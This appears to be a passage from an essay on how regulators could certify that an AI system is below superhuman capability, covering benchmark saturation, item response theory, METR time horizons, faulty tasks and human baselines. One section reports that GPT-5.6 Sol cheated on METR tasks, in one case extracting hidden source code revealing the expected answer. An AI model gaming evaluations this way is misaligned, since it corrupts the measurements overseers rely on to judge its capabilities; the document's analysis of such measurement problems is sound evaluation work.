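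Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, start from the same theorem and conclude that developers should build systems from operations they have already proven safe, rather than try to verify an arbitrary model afterwards. Gumbau Mezquita replies that such a guarantee may no longer hold once the system modifies itself, and proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether it will. This is a good reason to limit a capability certificate to one fixed version of a system and to test again whenever the system changes.

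In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar shows that the same agent can count as AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another, so a claim that an agent is AGI is incomplete unless it names the distribution. The same is true of a claim that a system is below a threshold. Suppose the law counts a system as general if it is competent on 95% of a task list, and a system manages 94%. Changing the list so that the system fails only 5% of the tasks would move it over the threshold, even though the system itself hasn't changed. Its developer would therefore have an interest in how the regulator draws up the list.

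Majumdar's paper, which contains the undecidability theorem, also gives the kind of statement a certificate needs, a bound on the error of an ordinary test. If a system is tested on $n$ tasks drawn from a fixed distribution, the expected gap between its average score and its true score is at most $\sqrt{2I/n}$, where $I$ is the amount of information the system has absorbed about those particular tasks. With $I = 10$ (in natural units), the bound is 14 percentage points for 1,000 tasks and 4.5 points for 10,000.

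### What a task list leaves out

Even a long list of well-measured abilities has gaps, including combinations of skills. Majumdar's definition includes, as an axiom, that an agent competent at two tasks is usually competent at the two together, given a moderately larger budget. The paper has to assume this because results on the separate tasks don't imply it. Twenty abilities make 190 pairs, so testing just the pairs directly would take about 87,000 tasks, at 460 per pair, the number needed for a five-point gap under favourable conditions.

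A system can also fall short of the best humans at each of two skills and still beat every human at the combination. Say the best chemist solves 90% of the chemistry problems but only 40% of the programming problems, and the best programmer the reverse. A system solves 80% of each. On projects that need one problem of each kind solved, with independent chances of success, the system succeeds 64% of the time and either expert alone 36%. (The two experts working together would reach 81%, so the law also has to choose between individuals and teams.)

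Some evaluators now test whole projects for this sort of reason. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes small numbers of long, messy, real-world tasks, which researchers study in detail instead of scoring automatically. In the first trial, an AI agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store with one avoidable manual intervention. The paper presents such trials as an early warning and a complement to benchmarks. A success can reveal a combined ability that separate tests missed, but a handful of failures would be only weak evidence that the ability is absent.

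Tests of a single copy also miss what groups of copies can do. If one copy solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 500 independent copies have a 99% chance of solving it at least once, which is enough if someone can recognise the right answer. Copies that divide up the work and check each other's results might do things that no number of separate attempts would achieve. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August 2026 on a group of about 1,200 agents. A certificate based on tests of one agent gives no estimate of what a group that size can do.

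Evaluations can also miss abilities that nobody thought to test. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses a model to search for them. A "scientist" model proposes a new kind of task and writes the code to run it. It discards the proposal if it is too close to earlier ones, and otherwise the model under test attempts the task several times. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new kinds of task at roughly ten cents each. Surprisingly, GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) builds on this method. It prompts for tasks that reveal surprising abilities or failures and that separate stronger models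 from weaker ones.

This is real progress, because it finds things that human test-writers miss and gives a rough estimate of how much remains to be found. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the proposals were still new, compared with 27% over the whole run, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't found everything GPT-4o could do. Even if the figure fell to zero, it would show only that the scientist model could no longer propose anything new. The automatic marking also agreed less well with human judgement on very difficult tasks, which matter most when a system is close to superhuman level.

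### When tests thin out at the top

Difficult tests are usually scarcer than easy ones. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model the consequences. They place dangerous capability on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and assume that testers can rank their tests along it. At each level $u$ the tests have a detection rate $r(u)$. A system never passes a test above its true level, and the testers' estimate is the highest level at which a test detected the capability. For a system whose true level is $y_t$, the probability that the estimate comes out no higher than $y$ is

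$$\exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

They set the danger threshold at 5 and compare two testing regimes, one with four times the detection rate of the other. If the rate is constant at every level, the weaker regime has a chance of just under 0.1 of still having missed the crossing when systems reach level 10. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests, this chance rises to 0.4. A rate of 0.5 below the drop reproduces this figure, since one unit of the scale at 0.5 and four units at 0.1 give $e^{-0.9} \approx 0.41$. The stronger regime still misses only about one crossing in ten. If the threshold is above the drop, both regimes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

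The estimate also becomes badly biased. With the same rates, the weaker regime underestimates a system at level 6 by 1.9 units on average and a system at level 10 by 4.6. The most dangerous system possible therefore gets an average estimate of 5.4. The stronger regime underestimates the same two systems by 0.5 and 3.6. Excellent tests below the drop do little to correct the estimate for systems far above it.

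Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and real abilities don't line up on one scale. They also estimate only a lower bound on what systems can do and leave the upper bound to future work. Still, their formula gives the risk of false clearance. If the rate $r$ is constant, a system at a distance $d$ above the line goes undetected with probability $e^{-rd}$. Keeping that probability below 5% requires $rd$ to be at least 3. At a rate of 2, the tests give this protection only against systems 1.5 units or more above the line. The required distance rises to 6 units at a rate of 0.5 and to 30 at a rate of 0.1, which is three times the length of the whole scale. At any of these rates, a system just above the line will almost always pass.

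### Predicting untested abilities from a general factor

Models that do well at one kind of intellectual task tend to do well at others, so testers can combine many scores into one estimate of general ability, called a *general factor*, and use it to predict abilities they haven't tested. This relies on an assumption about structure, of the kind that makes the parity case easy. The assumption is very persuasive for systems far below superhuman level, since a model that can't do school algebra doesn't need to be tested on research mathematics.

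When a model is closer to superhuman level, the accuracy of the prediction matters. Suppose that models' scores on a new kind of task have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.9 with the general factor. The prediction error then has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or about 4.4 points. If the errors are normally distributed, a model's predicted score must be about 7 points below that of the best humans to give 95% confidence that the model is below them on one untested ability. For the same confidence about all of 100 untested abilities, with independent errors, each predicted score must be about 14 points below. If the correlation is only 0.7, the two margins are about 12 and 23 points.

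The correlation comes from models trained in broadly similar ways, and it can fail badly for a model trained differently. Deep Fritz beat the world chess champion, but it would have scored at the bottom of any general test of intellectual ability. In a less extreme case, a developer might train a general model unusually hard in one field, and its scores in other fields wouldn't reveal how good it had become in that one. A certifier would therefore need to know what the model was trained to do before relying on the prediction.

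## Fixed benchmarks near their maximum score

Predictions of this kind start from scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. A benchmark is informative while the best systems still fail a good share of its tasks. It reaches *saturation* when they solve almost all of them, and their scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one system from another. A certifier needs to know whether a system that scores 98% can barely do the tasks or could also do much harder ones, but can't determine this from the score.

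### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They took the best five scores on each one and compared the gap between first and fifth place, $\Delta$, with the standard error of that gap, $SE$. Their saturation index is

$$S = \exp\left(-(\Delta/SE)^2\right),$$

which is 1 if the five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows beyond what chance would explain. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index was at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high saturation. On 14 of those it was at least 0.9.

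The figure of 29 depends a good deal on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the error. A few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions. To stop these from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20. Suppose the top model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth scores 90%. The index is then 0.95, which is very high saturation. With all 400 questions counted, it would be 0.38, which is only moderate. When they recalculated the index with the full counts, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation class. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

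The study also tested several features that people expect to keep a benchmark useful for longer. Hiding the test questions made no measurable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Using free-form answers instead of multiple choice didn't help, and neither did avoiding questions built from a template. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant to saturation, but they were also 16 months younger on average. The most consistent predictors of saturation were greater age and fewer questions. The effect of having fewer questions is partly built into the index, because the standard error shrinks as questions are added.

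Benchmarks written by experts were, however, less likely to be near their maximum score than others of the same age. Akhtar and colleagues give as one example ARC-AGI, the puzzle set on which Aguirre estimated o3's use of computation. Scores on ARC-AGI have since approached the maximum too. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a score of 97.5% for that model on the original version.

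A benchmark with a high index can still be useful to a certifier, because the five best models may be bunched at 30% instead of 95%. Akhtar and colleagues call bunching at a low score "stagnation". If the best humans score 80% on the same test, it can show that all five models fall well short of them.

### Why the upper limit disappears

*Item response theory* is a branch of statistics that estimates a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each task together, from the pattern of successes and failures. In its simplest form, a test-taker of ability $a$ solves a task of difficulty $b$ with probability $p$, where

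$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Take a test of 100 tasks, all of difficulty 0. Exact 95% intervals for the ability of a system that solves some or all of them work out as follows:

| Tasks solved | Estimated ability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
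| 90 | 2.2 | 1.5 to 3.0 |
| 99 | 4.6 | 2.9 to 8.3 |
| 100 | no finite estimate | 3.3 upwards |

The interval is more than six times as wide at 99 successes as at 50, and most of the extra width lies above the estimate. At 100 successes, the interval has no upper limit. A perfect score is at least as likely at any higher ability as at a lower one, because only failures can provide evidence of where a system's ability ends. A perfect score therefore gives only a lower limit, unlike the 300 failed break-ins, which gave only an upper one.

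The certifier needs harder tasks, because adding more tasks of the same difficulty helps very little. The information that one task gives about ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the system solves the task. About 25 tasks that the system solves 99% of the time therefore give as much information as one that it solves half the time.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that harder tests can take over as models approach the maximum score on easier ones. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The index ranks models well enough, but its units have no meaning outside the tests,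 as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The best humans would have to take many of the same benchmarks before the index could show where superhuman level begins.

### METR's time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

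METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits the curve

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t,$$

where $t$ is the human time. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The horizon is the value of $t$ at which the curve crosses 50%, or $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If a model's fitted chance of success is 80% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks, for example, its horizon is four hours.

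Now suppose that the longest tasks available take people eight hours, and a model solves 70% of them. The curve doesn't fall to 50% within the data, so METR would have to extend it. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, the horizon is about 19 hours. If each doubling cuts the odds by only 29%, the horizon is about 44 hours. The choice between these slopes would depend on the few failures on the longest tasks.

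METR has been in roughly this position since early 2026. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, this brought the upper limit down from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Three weeks later METR added the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which solves more than 80% of the suite. The first estimate for it was 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours, as Aigazine reported. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the estimate came down to about 12 hours, with an upper limit near 60. (Anthropic ended up surveying its own staff to rule out one dangerous level of capability in this model.)

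| Model | 50% time horizon | Upper 95% limit | Limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 60 hours | 5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | none | – |

The first three rows are METR's January figures, from before the correction. If a law put the superhuman line at a horizon of 40 hours, Opus 4.5 would be well below it on these numbers alone. The numbers would not be enough to certify Opus 4.6 as below the line, even though its estimate is less than a third of 40 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026) gives only the lower bound. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours measured with this suite is unreliable.

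The curve may also have the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 26 models, assuming only that difficulty never falls as human time increases, and their version predicted held-out results better. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes, so progress from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours. If difficulty also levels off somewhere beyond the longest tasks in the suite, a small improvement could let a model complete much longer tasks, and METR's data couldn't reveal this in advance.

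Cheating caused a different problem in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. METR usually marks attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and the top of that range is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as robust.

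Counting a cheated attempt as a failure makes sense when measuring what a model achieves within the rules, but it can make an upper limit on the model's capability too low, which is the more dangerous error. The model may have been able to solve the task without cheating and found a shorter way. A certifier should treat those attempts as missing data, fix the loophole and run the task again. METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but its reassuring evidence came from outside the test, as it did for the chess match of 1978. METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend.

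Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. The models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such shortfalls might show that a model falls outside a law that covers only systems matching people on *all* tasks, but they would be weak evidence that it falls outside a broader prohibition.

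Some critics think METR's horizons are much too high. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark implies. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. If Naam is right, a threshold set in benchmark hours would mostly produce false alarms, which are safer than missing a superhuman system. But his data show what employees achieved with the models using the tools they had, which is another lower bound on what the models could do.

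### Faulty tasks

All of this assumes that a failure means the system couldn't do the task. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks mark correct answers wrong, a perfect solver scores 70%. A regulator who had set the superhuman line at 75%, perhaps from experts' results on a smaller set of checked tasks, would certify every honest system as below superhuman level, however capable it was. Repeating the test would only make the 70% estimate more precise.

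Giving people the same faulty tasks removes the most serious part of this problem. Experts who would score 80% on sound tasks now score 56%, so the perfect solver still scores higher. But the faults shrink every real difference. A system five points below the experts on sound tasks appears only 3.5 points below, and detecting the gap takes about 1,260 tasks instead of about 460.

Faulty tasks also make up a growing share of failures as systems improve. Suppose that 5% of tasks reject every correct answer. These tasks account for about 12% of failures for a system that solves 60% of the sound tasks, 51% for one that solves 95%, and 84% for one that solves 99%. A certifier who treats the last few unsolved tasks as evidence of a system's limits may therefore be relying mainly on marking errors.

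OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That makes 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer could have scored as low as 84%. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. This increase doesn't reliably cancel out the effect of the faulty tests, and its size differs between models.

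FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors on a larger scale. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) is a corrected version. It was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. If every error had made the grading reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the whole collection. A low score on the old version was therefore weaker evidence of a limit on ability than it appeared.

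The corrected version lasted three months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 98%, or 42 of the 43 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) adds that the model then solved the last one and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. If the 43 problems are a fair sample, solving all of them on a first attempt would show with 95% confidence that a model can solve at least 93% of problems like these. It wouldn't set an upper limit on the model's ability, which is one reason for the interest in open mathematical problems.

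METR's tasks also needed repairs. When METR enlarged its suite in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. These changes affected about a third of a suite that researchers had built carefully and used for most of a year. Before counting a failure as evidence of inability, a certifier should check that the scoring accepts at least one correct solution, and preferably several that take different approaches. When only a dozen failures are left, a certifier can feasibly check them all by hand.

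### Which humans set the baseline

Errors in the human score matter just as much. In the early 2020s, specialised language systems outscored people on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks, and some people called the systems superhuman. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how the benchmark's creators had measured human performance. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of the ten tasks. But on most of the tasks, the systems had answered the full test set and the people only 100 questions, which in one case was 3% of the set. Workers on another task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues also found errors in the answer keys, and noted that a system can learn the quirks of a flawed data set from its training examples, while a person gets the question wrong.

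Most of these faults lowered the human score. A law that used that score as the threshold for superhuman language understanding would have prohibited several narrow systems in 2023 but left ChatGPT legal. ChatGPT scored 58% on one of the ten tasks, compared with 100% for people.

On most SuperGLUE tasks, however, the human baseline was the score of a small team, because it came from a majority vote, often among five workers. Five people who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, reach 94% by voting.

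METR's baseline is more careful, but the people in it are competent professionals with about five years' experience on average, and METR doesn't claim that they are the best in the world. About four people attempt each task. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had too few valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The shortage is worst for long tasks, which matter most for certification. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If experts estimate 20-hour tasks at ten hours, a model's measured time horizon can be half its true length, and the model could be wrongly certified as below superhuman level.

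Measuring more people on long tasks is expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and cost $960,000 at $300 an hour. The best performers in a field would charge more and might refuse to take part.

Even unlimited money wouldn't settle how many people to test. Suppose true scores in a profession follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of four random people will average about 60, the best of 100 about 75, the best of 1,000 about 82 and the best of 10,000 about 89. A system that scores 78 would beat everyone in a typical sample of 100 but lose to the best person in a typical sample of 1,000. Testing too few people sets the superhuman threshold too low, so some systems are wrongly judged superhuman. Using the top scorer on a short test sets it too high, because luck inflates the top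 score. Recruiting people who have already won competitions or prizes avoids much of the search, but a test that ordinary professionals can finish may be too easy to show how much better those people are.

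## Tests with room above the best human performers

To show whether a system is better than the best people, a test needs *headroom*, the range of its scale above the best human score. If the best human score is 80%, the headroom is 20 percentage points.

Tasks that nobody has solved leave the most room above the best human performers. If a system solves one, it has done something that people tried and failed to do. If it fails, it has done no worse than the best humans, so the failure is not evidence that it is below their level. A regulator can therefore treat success on an unsolved task as a reason to refuse a certificate, but cannot treat failure as a reason to grant one.

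Showing that a system is worse than the best humans takes far fewer tasks if those humans solve about half of them than if they solve nearly all or almost none. Suppose the best humans' odds of solving any task are 2.7 times the system's, a gap of one unit on the item response scale. On tasks that the best humans solve half the time, the system succeeds about 27% of the time. Roughly 30 such tasks are then enough to show that it is worse, with 95% confidence and 80% power, provided the tester knows the human success rate. If the best humans solve 98% of the tasks, the test needs about 200. If they solve 2%, it needs about 600, and the number grows without limit as the human success rate approaches zero.

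The most useful tasks for a certificate are therefore ones that the best people solve about half the time and almost everyone else fails. Easier tasks confirm that the system understands the instructions and that its harness works, while harder tasks can reveal that a system is superhuman.

### Open problems in mathematics

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Open Problems is a collection of research questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. The *FrontierMath* announcement presented the first 14, and the collection has since grown to 50. A computer program can check proposed solutions to every problem. One problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. No known technique can find one, even with a very large search, but checking a candidate is quick. Other problems ask for an algorithm that works for every whole number, and the program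 tests it on numbers for which nobody has an answer.

The mathematicians who contribute the problems grade them from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an AI's solution to a problem in the lowest grade, a conjecture from a 2019 paper that its two authors had been unable to settle.

Contributors also guess how long the mathematician best suited to a problem would have to work on it, full time, for a 50% chance of solving it. The guesses range from a few weeks to ten years. If they were accurate, these problems could support a certificate after all. A system as good as that mathematician, given equivalent working time, would fail five problems in a row only 3% of the time. But the contributors generally warned that their guesses might be no better than noise. If the real chance is 5% instead of 50%, the tester needs 59 failures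 in a row, which is more than the collection can supply.

Some of the problems may also have no solution, in which case every system fails them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) cites an estimate that 10–40% of the collection has no solution. It also reports that Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because the checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

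Adamczewski works at Epoch, and Bloom is a mathematician who catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. For their own benchmark, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that he considered the most difficult and interesting of those still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access.

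GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models tested resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra resolved five in all. One of the five was a conjecture Erdős made in 1931, which Astra disproved. Reaching the five took over $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

The 1931 conjecture shows how much a score can depend on the budget. Astra also disproved it during the official run, when it accidentally had more than $300 to spend because OpenAI had not yet published its prices. At the real prices the disproof cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it.

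Requiring a formal proof can also hide ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier Erdős problem for which an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to formalize a known result missing from the Lean library. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still run out of money while formalizing it.

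According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many came from a batch of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. A stronger model may have produced these, so they don't show that Astra could have done more. But treating the 3% score in September as a limit on what AI could do with these problems would have proved wrong within two months.

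The other four models' scores of zero don't show that they are worse than the best mathematicians, who would very probably also score zero with 72 hours for each problem. The zeros do support the other kind of negative claim, an upper limit on a success rate. For a model with no successes in 68 attempts, the 95% upper limit on how often it solves problems like these under these conditions is about 4.3%. For Astra, which had two successes, the limit is about 9%. These figures are a little lower than they would be if the list had included problems that AI had already solved. Bloom estimates that there were three to five of this standard.

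Solving an open problem is not superhuman in itself, since mathematicians do it all the time. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and were solved with small changes to well-known methods. A success shows more if people had already tried hard to solve the problem, so Adamczewski and Bloom chose mostly problems that had received a great deal of attention.

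The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have already solved in their own research, each with a short proof they never published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that, in the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions. Seven problems received at least one passing grade. The best model got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

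A failure here does count as a shortfall, because at least one person has succeeded. But the human standard combines the work of ten specialists, each of whom worked on a question from their own research for as long as they liked. Nobody has measured how many of the ten questions the best single mathematician could solve. Ten questions are also too few to measure the model's success rate precisely. With six successes, the 95% upper limit on that rate is 85%, and with seven it is 91%.

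### Scores without a maximum

Some tasks have answers that can be ranked from better to worse but no single right answer. In the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, people write programs for problems such as planning routes or schedules, and the best possible score is unknown. *ALE-Bench* (2025) turns past contests into a benchmark for AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends it and two others of the same type, AlgoTune and PostTrainBench. In AlgoTune, AI systems try to make numerical programs run faster. In PostTrainBench, they try to improve AI models through post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text.

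ALE-Bench has a big advantage for a certifier over the open mathematical problems, because people at many levels of skill have already done its tasks. AtCoder helped reproduce the original contest conditions, so a system's score can be compared with the contestants' scores. If a system's score would have placed it 200th in a contest, 199 people did better on the same task under the same rules. A system that beats every contestant can still score higher.

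However, it would be better to compare a system with one top contestant's scores over many contests than with the winner of each contest. Suppose the best programmer in the world wins one contest in five, because luck matters and the field is strong. An equally good system will also win about one in five. A regulator who certified any system that won none of three contests would certify this one 51% of the time.

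The best possible score on a task may also be only slightly above the best human score, even if nobody knows exactly what it is. Suppose the task is to find the shortest delivery route. If the best human route is 1,010 kilometres long, and a mathematical proof rules out any route shorter than 1,000, no system can improve on the human route by more than about 1%. Superhuman and merely excellent systems would then get nearly the same score. A certifier should estimate how much room is left above the best human result before relying on such a task.

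AlgoTune and PostTrainBench would need extra work before they could compare a system with the best humans. If a system makes a program run four times faster, this shows that it improved on the existing program, but not whether it is better or worse than a top programmer. Finding that out would require strong programmers to spend a comparable amount of time on the same program.

Another weakness of old contests is that models may have seen good solutions in training. This raises their scores, so it causes false alarms more often than false clearances.

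### Difficulty computed in advance

Normally nobody knows how hard a task is until people or systems have tried it. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, calculates the difficulty of a puzzle before any strong model has attempted it. Each puzzle is a sequence to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is to go clockwise round the Mediterranean.

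The difficulty of a puzzle depends on how much help a small language model, the reference model, needs to solve it. If $p$ is a hint that leads the model to the right continuation, the difficulty is

$$Kt = \min_p \left\{ c(p) + \log_2 \tau(p) \right\}.$$

Here $c(p)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the hint, given the visible part of the sequence, and $\tau(p)$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes to reach the answer. A hint that the model could easily have guessed needs few bits, and a surprising one needs many. A 40-bit hint that takes 1,024 tokens to work through gives a difficulty of 50 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work for a solver who searches systematically for the rule.

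A puzzle must also have only one reasonable answer. Hernández-Orallo rejects a puzzle if another rule that is about as simple fits the visible terms but continues them differently. An AI model produced 151 puzzles, of which 107 were valid and 71 had a single reasonable answer. For 51 of those, a reference model, Qwen3-14B, could reach the answer with some hint, so he could compute their difficulty.

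He gave the puzzles to 12 models. Success fell as the computed difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 12, had an estimated success rate of two-thirds at 129 bits and one-third at 190 bits. The hardest puzzle had a difficulty of 380 bits, so the test has a lot of room above the strongest model, although few puzzles lie in that range.

This is impressive for a test that a small model can help to build, but the test can't support a certificate yet because no people have taken it. The superhuman line could be at 100 bits or at 300. Finding out would be fairly cheap. Paying 50 excellent puzzle-solvers $300 an hour to spend half an hour on each of the 51 puzzles would cost about $380,000.

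Even with human scores, the units would depend on the reference model. If Phi-4, another small model, replaces Qwen3-14B, the hardest puzzle is 187 bits, barely above the 178 at which GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls to one-third. The computed difficulty may also be too high, because the search for hints may have missed a simpler one.

The puzzles test one narrow skill and draw mostly on Western cultural knowledge. For the ten models with scores on both, ability on this test has a correlation of 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Predicting one from the other would leave errors about 65% as large as the spread between models. A certificate based on sequence puzzles would therefore show little about chemistry or law.

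### Scales calibrated to the human population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, start from people instead. They define the level of a task by the proportion $p$ of the world's population who would succeed at it:

$$L = -\log_B p.$$

With a base $B$ of 10, one person in ten can do a level 1 task, one in a hundred can do a level 2 task, and so on. The levels are defined the same way for 18 abilities and types of knowledge, so a regulator could in principle compare reasoning with reading comprehension.

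This would be a useful way to write a law. A legislature could set the threshold at a level that one person in a million reaches, rather than at "the best humans", so the threshold wouldn't depend on how many people a tester recruited.

$p$ is hard to estimate because nobody has tested a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues took results from school examinations and reasoning tests and asked language models to adjust them for the rest of the world. To check the method, they gave the models the results of one group, such as younger people, and asked them to predict the results of the whole sample. On one set of reasoning questions, the predictions were off by only three or four percentage points, compared with about seven for the group's unadjusted results. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The adjustment also seems to have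 made the ranking of TIMSS questions worse, since the predictions had correlations of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted results.

An error of three percentage points in the measured human success rate matters little for a question that half of humanity can answer, but it matters a great deal near the superhuman line. If one person in 10,000 can do a task, its level is 4. Adding three percentage points to that success rate lowers the level to 1.5.

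Data on ordinary people also provide very little information about the very best. The best of about eight billion people would be at level 9.9, but the scales currently end with an open category at level 5. Romero and colleagues also found that the base has to differ between abilities. It was about 5 for knowledge and 32 for the volume of material in a task. On these figures, about one person in 3,500 can do a level 5 task that tests knowledge, and about one in 34 million can do a level 5 task that tests volume. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so a higher level hardly changes how many people succeed. The scales could help with a threshold near the average person, but they can't yet locate one near the top.

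### Tests that models write for one another

Test-writers may eventually find it hard to think of tasks that separate the strongest systems. In *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose that the systems write the tasks themselves. In their game, SepaRank, one model, the *proposer*, writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. Other models, the *solvers*, each state a probability that the committed answer is yes.

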